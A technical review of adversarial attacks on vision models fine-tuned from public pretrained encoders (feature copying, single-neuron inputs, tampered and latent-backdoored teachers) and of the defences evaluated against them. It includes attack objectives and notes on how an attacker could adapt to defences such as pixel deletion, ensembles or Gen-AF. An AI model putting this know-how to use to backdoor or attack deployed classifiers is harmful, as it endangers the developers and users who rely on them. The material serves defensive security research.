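The generator trained on CIFAR-10 did slightly worse than the others before fine-tuning and lost the most afterward. This would follow from the inequality above if its copies were less exact and left less room for drift. The other two generators had identical scores on the frozen encoder but still lost different amounts, which is possible because a 100% success rate doesn't measure how much room is left.

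The selection of six encoders also favours the attack, because it excludes the four on which the attack had done worst against frozen STL10 students: BYOL, W-MSE, MoCo v2+ and MoCo v3.

Lei and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a pre-trained encoder is already close to convergence, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. They do not report how far the weights moved, the learning rate or the length of the fine-tuning. Convergence on the original training objective would not by itself keep the weights in place, because the student trains on a new objective that may change them. A more plausible reason is that the two tasks are similar, since STL10 contains mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, on which the encoders were pre-trained.

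However, full fine-tuning can greatly weaken an attack even when the encoder was pretrained on the same dataset. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three public encoders to classify ImageNet photographs. Two had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the third, DINOv2, on a larger collection that includes it. The researchers' attack uses the original encoder to alter an image so that its features move away from their original values. It reduced accuracy to between 0.2% and 9.9% when the encoder was frozen. After full fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was between 84.5% and 92.4%.

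The drift argument works slightly differently for an untargeted attack like this one. The attacker wants a large gap between the altered image and its original, so the attack fails only if the difference in drift cancels most of that gap. The difference evidently did so here, even though the images were familiar to the encoder. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million training images, so the fine-tuning may have been much longer than Lei and colleagues'. The attack was also weaker, since it changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and Lei and colleagues probably allowed more.

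### Which differences matter

At least four differences could explain why these results conflict. A higher learning rate or longer training can move the weights further, and so can a new task that is less like the teacher's. A stronger attack leaves a smaller gap on the teacher and can tolerate more drift. The number of classes also affects the figures, because a student with two classes can make only one wrong prediction for each input, while one with 102 classes can make many errors that don't help a targeted attacker.

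None of the experiments with altered images isolates these factors. Wang and colleagues' students differ in all of them at once, and neither Lei and colleagues nor Pulfer and colleagues varied the learning rate or the length of training. A decisive experiment would use one teacher, one task and one set of altered images, change one training setting at a time, and measure ‖D(x') − D(x_r)‖ along with the success rate. Until then, developers can infer little about a student's safety from the fact that it was fully fine-tuned, because a student trained briefly at a low learning rate may be nearly as vulnerable as a frozen one.

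### Driving one neuron after retraining

Rezaei and Liu varied one factor, the number of retrained layers. They made their single-neuron images on the original VGG-Face, while the developer retrained the student from progressively earlier layers, as far back as the third of the network's five convolutional blocks. With more layers retrained, the share of accepted images fell and the number of attempts needed to trigger every class rose, but most images still worked. The student's accuracy also fell, because it had too little data to train so many layers. They concluded that retraining more layers is not an effective defence.

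Their attack can tolerate a lot of drift because it doesn't have to match anything. With an activation of a on neuron i, the lead of class j over class k in the retrained student is

a · (w_ji − w_ki) + (w_j − w_k) · D(x') + b_j − b_k.

In the earlier example, the activation a was 1,000 and the two weights were 0.05 and 0.02, so the lead was 30. If drift lowered a to 700 and changed nothing else, the lead would still be 21, and the student would still assign its answer a probability close to 1. Copying a reference image does not give an attacker this extra margin against drift.

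The attacker also counts a match with any enrolled person as a success, so drift that changes which class a neuron triggers hinders the attack only if the attacker wants to match one particular person. The rising number of attempts suggests that retraining made some classes harder to reach.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured a high error rate on fully fine-tuned students, which also suggests that this attack often still works after retraining. But that rate includes any misclassification, and it is lower than the rates Chin and colleagues found when the developer had trained only the head. The two studies used different settings, so the difference only roughly indicates how much retraining weakens the attack.

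### Tampered teachers

When the attacker has tampered with the teacher, retraining can also undo the changes to its weights. Ji and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the whole student for longer. For skin lesions, the attack's success rate settled at about 96% from 400 rounds of training onwards, with an average confidence of about 0.865. The results stopped changing after about 125 rounds for speech and about 60 for the steering system. The student's performance levelled off in all three cases too, so more training of the same kind would probably not have removed the fault.

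When the developer of the speech student froze the tampered feature extractor, every trigger worked, with an average confidence of 0.962. When the developer retrained the whole model, 96% of them did, with a confidence of 0.943. Freezing reduced the student's accuracy by about 12%, so this developer had a good reason to retrain, but retraining gave very little protection.

The edits may last because of how the attacker chooses which weights to change. The method changes only weights that strongly affect how the model processes the trigger but hardly affect how it processes the reference input, which stands in for all other inputs. If those weights also matter little for the student's training images, training should change them little. The trigger is not in the training set, so training never penalizes the model's error on it. Ji and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it has limits,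 since training tended to undo edits to the layer nearest the output.

Latent backdoors proved much more fragile. In its main test, *Regula Sub-rosa* tied the trigger to layer 14 of a 16-layer face model and varied which layers the developer froze. The attack succeeded every time when the developer froze the first 14 or 15 layers. Retraining layer 15 made no difference, as expected for a layer after the collision. But when the developer retrained any layer before layer 14, the success rate dropped to zero.

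Retraining more layers was the only defence these researchers tried that worked. But with a fixed set of training images, the student became less accurate as the developer retrained more layers, because it began to overfit its small training set. Wang and colleagues' face student lost nearly 23 percentage points of accuracy when they trained every layer instead of only the head, although their flower student gained accuracy from full retraining. The defence therefore reduces accuracy least for students that need retraining anyway, and most for those whose task resembles the teacher's.

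The developer doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, and the attacker's instructions will recommend freezing that layer. *Regula Sub-rosa* suggests that developers try the attack on the downloaded teacher, find the earliest layer at which it works, and retrain from there. An attacker with more data and computing power might be able to use an earlier layer, and the developer would then have to retrain more of the network, possibly all of it.

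The face experiments for both Ji and colleagues' edit and the latent backdoor used versions of VGG-Face, but full retraining left the edit almost intact and removed the backdoor. The edit has to move just one picture and its noisy copies, whereas the backdoor has to give every image with the trigger nearly the same features. That may make the backdoor easier to disrupt, but the training settings also differed, and nobody has compared the two attacks on the same student. Jin and colleagues also found latent backdoors fragile in later tests, while the programmable trojan kept about half its success.

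### Attacks designed to survive retraining

An attacker who expects retraining can aim at the part of the network that changes least. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, chose the early layers, because their general-purpose detectors usually change little during fine-tuning. Their method, the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack, computes a perturbation δ that makes the neuron values in an early layer K as large as possible, roughly by maximising

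‖f_K(x + δ)‖²

over many images x. The attacker needs only the pre-trained model, and can add the same perturbation to any image sent to any student built from it.

The disturbance appears at a layer where the drift D(x) is small, so it reaches the student's later layers almost unchanged. Even if those layers have changed a great deal, they have to process a signal much stronger than anything in their training data. Ban and Dong also add random noise of varying strength while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on the attacker's particular images. They tested the method on ten tasks and report much higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved on fine-tuned models.

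The attacker gives up control in exchange for this durability, because raising neuron values causes errors but doesn't determine which class the model predicts. To choose the class, the attacker would have to copy a reference image's features at the same early layer, where Wang and colleagues' targeted attack on faces almost always failed. Late layers are easier to copy than early ones but change more under fine-tuning, so a targeted attacker, unlike an untargeted one, has to compromise between them.

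*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) attacks vision transformers by distorting their features at one layer. It chooses that layer separately for each teacher, because the best one depended on how the teacher had been trained. The attack used layer 1 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and layer 8 for both DINO, another self-supervised model, and AugReg, which learned from labelled images. The paper suggests that older models trained with labels are most vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, and newer self-supervised ones in their early layers. DINO doesn't fit that pattern well, so an attacker would do better to test several layers than to rely on the pattern.

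The same work includes one of the few measurements that bear directly on drift. It passed clean and altered images through both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model and compared the two models' features at layer 8, using a score based on cosine similarity. By this measure, the altered images' features drifted less than those of clean images. One possible reason is that fine-tuning adjusts the network's response to ordinary pictures and has less effect on patterns that ordinary pictures rarely produce.

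This helps explain why a disturbance computed on the teacher can still disrupt the student. It is less informative about targeted attacks, which depend on whether fine-tuning shifts the features of the altered image and the reference image in the same way. If the features of the reference, an ordinary picture, shift further than those of the altered image, the gap between them could grow. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure changes in the length of a feature vector.

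Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide backdoor survives by another route, since its attacker rehearses the developer's fine-tuning instead of relying on layers that change little.

### Low-rank updates

Retraining every weight of a large encoder takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers now train a small number of added weights instead. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses

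W + BC.

If W is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and C is 8 by 768, so the developer trains only 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

A low-rank update also restricts drift. For one linear layer, E in the earlier formula becomes BC, and the difference in drift is B(C(x' − x_r)). C reduces the difference between the two images to eight numbers, so any part of it that doesn't change those numbers doesn't affect the drift. If x' − x_r has only a small component along the eight directions that training selects, the collision should survive, but this isn't guaranteed, because the update can be strong in those directions and a real encoder has many such layers with non-linear steps between them.

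Pulfer and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the three encoders mentioned above. For LoRA, they applied rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices in each attention layer. The table shows the students' accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Encoder | Attack | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
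|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | Features | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | Features | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | Class scores | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Class scores | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Class scores | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA protected the students very little. It raised accuracy under the feature attack by 4 to 10 percentage points, while full fine-tuning raised it by at least 74. This is the clearest available comparison of two fine-tuning methods, because the encoders, task and attacks stayed the same.

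The attack on class scores survived LoRA even better, although Wang and colleagues had found that such attacks rarely carry over from a teacher to a student. Unlike Wang and colleagues' students, these had the same ImageNet classes as the model on which Pulfer and colleagues computed the attack. A student with new classes would probably resist it better, so the rows for the feature attack are more relevant to most developers.

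*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) studied a different problem, but its results suggest the same conclusion. It fine-tuned public models so that each depended on a secret key, then attacked them with methods adapted to the defence. The fully fine-tuned models resisted these attacks, but the LoRA-tuned ones did not.

Both of Pulfer and colleagues' attacks were untargeted, so their results don't show how often an attacker could make a LoRA-tuned student output a chosen class. Targeted copying is harder because the altered image has to stay close to one particular point rather than just far from its original. Its success rates would probably fall between those for frozen and fully retrained students, and closer to the frozen ones when the new task resembles the teacher's.

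## Defences and how well they hold

Some defences deliberately separate a student from its teacher, which fine-tuning does only as a side effect of learning the new task. Others disturb the input, combine several students, harden the encoder, or check the teacher before anyone builds on it. All of these are broader than activation checks and open-set classifiers, which catch single-neuron inputs, or nearest-neighbour filters, which catch poisons. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from attacks designed for undefended students, so it doesn't show how well they would hold against an attacker who knew of the defence and adapted to it.

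### Moving the student away from the teacher

Wang and colleagues take a finished student with frozen layers, unfreeze everything and retrain it on the same images, with the added condition that its features must end up some distance from the teacher's. Write T_K(x) and S_K(x) for the feature vectors that the teacher and the student compute at layer K, the last one the developer had frozen. The retraining solves

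minimise the classification loss, subject to (sum over training images x of ‖|W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x))‖) > D_th.

The symbol ∘ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. |W| holds one number for each neuron, the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, so neurons with more influence on the next layer count for more. D_th is the required distance, which the developer can raise until accuracy falls too far.

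| Student | Accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, before | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, after | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, before | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, after | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

The success rate given for targeted attacks on irises before the defence doesn't match the 95.9% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the defence cut the success rate by more than 80 percentage points. It also made the iris student model more accurate, apparently because retraining found better weights. But the defence hardly helped against untargeted attacks, in which any misclassification will do. It also lengthened training, which for faces rose from several minutes to two hours.

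The defence also hid the teacher's identity. With the right teacher's fingerprint images, the Gini coefficient of the student's output was above 0.98, far above the 0.1 that would have identified the teacher. Ordinary retraining has much the same effect, since the traffic-sign and flower students never scored below 0.839. Wang and colleagues did not test the defence against Chen and colleagues' later fingerprinting method, which needs only class names.

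Wang and colleagues see no clear countermeasure, because an attacker without the training data cannot reproduce the retrained student, but they did not test any. Their objective also rewards any large drift in features, even drift that all images share. If K is the layer before a linear head, retraining could add the same long vector to every image's features and adjust the head's biases to cancel it, which would leave every collision intact. Targeted success fell, so the retrained students did not change only in this way. Still, an attacker with similar images could retrain several copies of the teacher under the same condition and look for an altered image that works on all of them.

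### Starting again from random weights

Chin and colleagues discard the teacher's weights altogether. They had compared five training methods on five tasks and found that the single-neuron attack worked more often the closer a student stayed to its teacher, whether they measured closeness in weights or in features. Their method, Renofeation, starts from random weights and uses the teacher only as a guide, minimising

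classification loss + λ · (sum over layers l of ‖S_l(x) − T_l(x)‖²).

The second term makes the student imitate the teacher's features on the training images. To keep this imitation loose, the method randomly drops 10% of the features during training and averages many snapshots of the weights taken along the way to get the final weights.

The table shows results for ResNet-18, averaged over the five tasks. An attack counts as successful if it causes any error on an image that the student had classified correctly.

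| Training method | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Teacher's weights, with feature imitation | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Random weights, with feature imitation | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Random weights, no teacher | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Feature imitation gives a student most of the accuracy it would otherwise get from the teacher's weights. It forces the two networks to agree only on the training images, and Chin and colleagues suggest that they can therefore differ on other images, including altered ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, was a much weaker defence here. Adding it to the method in the second row reduced attack success only to 54.7%.

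Renofeation takes 90,000 training steps before the averaging phase, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. It was also six percentage points less accurate on dog breeds than the second method in the table. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the teacher's weights already suited that task unusually well. When the researchers kept only a third of the training images, the average gap between the two methods grew from 1.3 to 2.7 points.

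Chin and colleagues did not test the defence against a targeted attack or an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could no longer rely on shared weights, but the student still learns to imitate the teacher's features, so images optimised against many models trained to imitate the teacher might also work against the student.

### Keeping only the weights the task needs

Renofeation did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it. It was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse with ResNet50 than with ResNet18, whereas Chin and colleagues had found the reverse. The disagreement may be because Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 30,000 steps, a third of what Chin and colleagues had used.

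Their own method, ReMoS, keeps most of the teacher and removes weights that the new task seldom uses:

1. Pass the student's training images through the teacher and count how many of them activate each neuron above a threshold.
2. Give each weight a usage figure, the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
3. Rank all the weights by usage and again by size, from lowest to highest, and subtract the size rank from the usage rank.
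4. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero, then fine-tune the whole network as usual.

ReMoS ranks weights from lowest to highest by usage and by size, subtracts each weight's size rank from its usage rank, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Among 1,000 weights, for example, one ranked 200th for usage and 900th for size scores −700 and is removed. The method targets large weights that matter to the teacher but not to the student, on the theory that these carry many of the teacher's weaknesses. According to *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, ReMoS removes only about 10% of the weights in ResNet18 and 3% in ResNet50.

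Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ReMoS reduced errors from the single-neuron attack by 75% on ResNet18 and 78% on ResNet50, and errors from a latent backdoor by 86%. Accuracy fell by less than 2%. ReMoS adds a few minutes of work, and the student then trains about as fast as usual. On text models, it reduced backdoor errors by only 50% to 61% on average. For one film-review classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, they fell only from 96.5% to 85.9%. A later method from *Model Re-engineering* removes more of the irrelevant weights and improved on ReMoS for images. In one comparison on ResNet18, the average error rate under attack was 44% with fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with the newer method.

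Zhang and colleagues took all their attacks unchanged from earlier work and did not include feature copying. ReMoS might not stop it, because the attacker copies features from an image that belongs to one of the student's classes. The student's own data activates those features, so ReMoS tends to keep the weights behind them. An attacker who can guess the task could also run the first three steps of ReMoS on similar pictures and predict roughly which weights will survive.

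### Changing the input or combining students

A developer whose student model is already in use may prefer a defence that doesn't change its weights. Wang and colleagues tried deleting random pixels from each input before classifying it. They did this three times per image and took the majority answer, or a random one of the three if all differed. An altered image depends on many small coordinated changes, so deleting pixels should affect its classification more than that of an ordinary photograph.

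Deleting about 40% of the pixels reduced targeted success on faces to 30.3% and accuracy to 91.4%. The neuron-distance method achieved almost the same protection and lost less than half as much accuracy. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.5% of the time. The defence was useless for irises, where deleting only 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.9% and left targeted success at 55.5%.

An attacker who knows about the deletions can prepare for them. Instead of matching the reference features for one complete image, the attacker minimises the average distance over many random deletions,

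average over random masks m of D(f_K(m ∘ x'), f_K(x_r)),

where each mask m sets some pixels to zero. The result depends less on any particular pixel. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this countermeasure, which had already worked against similar defences, but they did not measure how much of the attack's success it would restore.

Other ways of disturbing the input look no better. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied nineteen effects, including noise, blur and compression, to the inputs of a traffic-sign student model under two untargeted attacks. Even at full strength, no effect brought the success rate of one of the attacks below 40%. The mildest fog and snow effects reduced accuracy on unattacked images by more than 50% on average. Passing inputs through a generative model can work better, as Akbarian and colleagues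 found on ImageBind, but Zhou and colleagues considered training such a model too expensive for most developers.

Wang and colleagues also proposed building several students from different teachers and letting them vote. An image that copies features on one teacher would then change only one vote. They did not test this, and noted that the attacker could simply add up the losses:

minimise D(f_1(x'), f_1(x_r)) + D(f_2(x'), f_2(x_r)) + D(f_3(x'), f_3(x_r)).

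With three students and a majority vote, the attacker needs two of the copies to work. They have to imitate three sets of features within the same limit on pixel changes, so each copy would probably be less exact. It is an open question how much less exact the copies would be in targeted attacks. The defence would probably do poorly against untargeted attacks, since a single perturbation that Huang and colleagues optimised against 64 encoders removed most of the accuracy of encoders outside that set.

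### Hardening one encoder

Developers who start from a public encoder have trouble using adversarial training as a defence. When Zhou and colleagues applied it only to the head, untargeted attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the frozen encoder remained just as vulnerable. Applying it to the whole encoder can destroy the general-purpose features that made the encoder worth reusing.

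Their method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the encoder and the head on altered images with correct labels, but changes the encoder fifty times more slowly than the head. An additional loss term preserves the layout of the feature space. For each pair of training images i and j, let c_ij be their relative similarity when both are clean, and a_ij the same figure when both are altered. The extra term is

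R = sum over pairs of [c_ij · log(c_ij / a_ij) + (1 − c_ij) · log((1 − c_ij) / (1 − a_ij))].

It is zero when the altered images have the same pattern of similarities as the clean ones, and it grows as the two patterns diverge.

The second stage is meant to recover accuracy. Zhou and colleagues perturb the weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the network's performance on altered images drops. They then freeze the most sensitive layers and retrain the least sensitive 20% on clean images.

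The slow learning rate is essential. In an ablation on STL10, accuracy after the first stage was 77.8% with an encoder learning rate of 0.0001, 56.1% with 0.001, and 24.5% with 0.01.

In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues adapted a SimCLR encoder, trained on ImageNet without labels, to STL10. Gen-AF raised accuracy on clean images from 62.8% to 68.7%, and accuracy under five untargeted attacks stayed between 62.3% and 68.7%. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, reached about 51% on both clean and attacked images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* describes the Gen-AF result as a fall from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the first figure is for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for one trained on ImageNet. Gen-AF left the CIFAR-10 encoder's clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.1%.

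Gen-AF loses accuracy in other cases. With the BYOL encoder trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on STL10 dropped from 83.2% to 60.6%. Its protection is also uneven. One student classified 84.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 14.2% under Ban and Dong's attack on early layers.

Gen-AF also weakened the backdoor in a tampered encoder. BadEncoder's trigger had worked on about 99% of images in two student models, but after Gen-AF it worked on 3.2% of traffic signs and 30.7% of house numbers. Unlike Poison-then-Hide, these backdoors were not designed to survive such training.

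The attackers in these tests knew the public encoder, and some also had its training data, but none targeted the hardened student or tried to imitate it. This omission matters more than usual because the published algorithm makes its altered images only once, before training starts. Adversarial training normally keeps making new ones as the network changes, so that it can't just learn to handle a fixed set. An attacker could run Gen-AF on the same encoder with similar pictures, then craft images to fool the resulting model.

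### Three encoders and a vote

ZePAD, the defence in the *Zero-Sacrifice* paper from February 2026, combines hardening with an ensemble. The developer takes two public encoders trained by different methods and fine-tunes both on altered images, using the same similarity term as Gen-AF. The developer also trains a third encoder from scratch on clean local data. Each encoder gets its own head.

To combine the three answers, ZePAD takes the highest class probability m_i from each head and converts it into a confidence score,

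c_i = m_i · exp(3(m_i − 0.5)).

It then averages the three sets of probabilities, weighting each by its share of the total confidence. The exponential gives confident answers much more weight. A head with m = 0.9 has a score of 2.99, about six times that of a head with m = 0.5. The idea is that the clean encoder will be the most confident on ordinary images, and the hardened encoders on altered ones.

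The table shows averages over eleven public encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is Zhou, Hu and colleagues' untargeted generator from 2023, limited to 10 brightness levels.

| Student's task | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ZePAD | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 22.4% | 78.3% |
| STL10 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
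| ANIMALS10 | 88.5% | 98.1% | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 74.9% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% | 73.4% | 33.2% | 62.5% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 87.0% |

Accuracy on clean images improves most for tasks unlike CIFAR-10. The gains probably come more from the third encoder, which learns from the student's own data, than from any security benefit. In an ablation on ANIMALS10, removing that encoder reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended student. The claim of "zero sacrifice" holds on average, but clean accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points with the SupCon encoder on CIFAR-10.

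A developer can harden the public encoders once and reuse them for several tasks, but the protection is weaker. Accuracy on house numbers under attack was 59.5% after hardening on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.0% after hardening on house numbers. Running three encoders took about 30% longer than running one and used more than twice the memory.

The confidence formula adds little accuracy. Across five encoders, a plain average of the three answers gave 75.8% accuracy under attack, and the weighted version gave 77.7%. The formula may also help an attacker. Suppose the clean encoder's head gives the right class 0.9, one hardened encoder's head gives it 0.6, and the attacker gets the other hardened encoder's head to give a wrong class 0.95. The confidence scores are 2.99, 0.81 and 3.66. The wrong class then receives 47% of the weighted total from one head, and the right class receives 43% from the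 other two. A good feature copy produces this kind of confident error because the head gives it the same probabilities as its reference image.

In the hardest test, labelled white-box in the paper, the attacker had both public encoders but neither the hardened versions nor the local encoder. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 52.4% on the ImageNet classes to 89.1% on house numbers. The test used existing attacks, none designed to defeat the vote. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising the limit on pixel changes from 10 to 16 brightness levels reduced accuracy under attack from 79.5% to 57.8%.

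Gen-AF and ZePAD both assume an untargeted attacker. Hardening should also make reference features harder to copy, as Engstrom and colleagues found for networks trained to resist small perturbations. However, these results include no success rate for a targeted attack such as Lei and colleagues' generator.

### Checking the teacher

A developer can at least check that the downloaded teacher is the one its publisher released by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the one the publisher lists. The hash is a short number computed from the file, and changing a single weight changes it. This check is useless if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, so publishers can add a digital signature, made with a secret key that only they hold.

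In 2018, Ji and colleagues saw two difficulties with signing models. Many models were large and slow to check, and developers often converted them to a different number format, such as 16 bits per weight instead of 32. Conversion changes the file, so the signature no longer matches. Size is a minor obstacle today, since an ordinary computer can hash a file of several gigabytes in seconds. The format problem remains, and the simplest solution is to verify the original file before converting it.

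Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, displays hashes for large files, supports signed uploads and scans files for malicious code. In the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST also recommends scanning model files and storing them in formats that cannot run code. These precautions protect the developer's computer, but they don't detect a latent backdoor, because it consists of ordinary weights in an ordinary file. A valid signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the publisher trained the model honestly.

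Inspecting the weights is much harder, and detectors have caught some tampered encoders but missed others. Zhou and colleagues consider backdoors relatively easy to avoid by not downloading from untrusted sources. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the trusted source being honest and secure.

Even perfect verification of the teacher does not protect the student from the other attacks, because copying features, driving a neuron, training a generator and poisoning the training images all use the genuine published weights. A signature confirms only that the developer has those weights, which are also available to the attacker.
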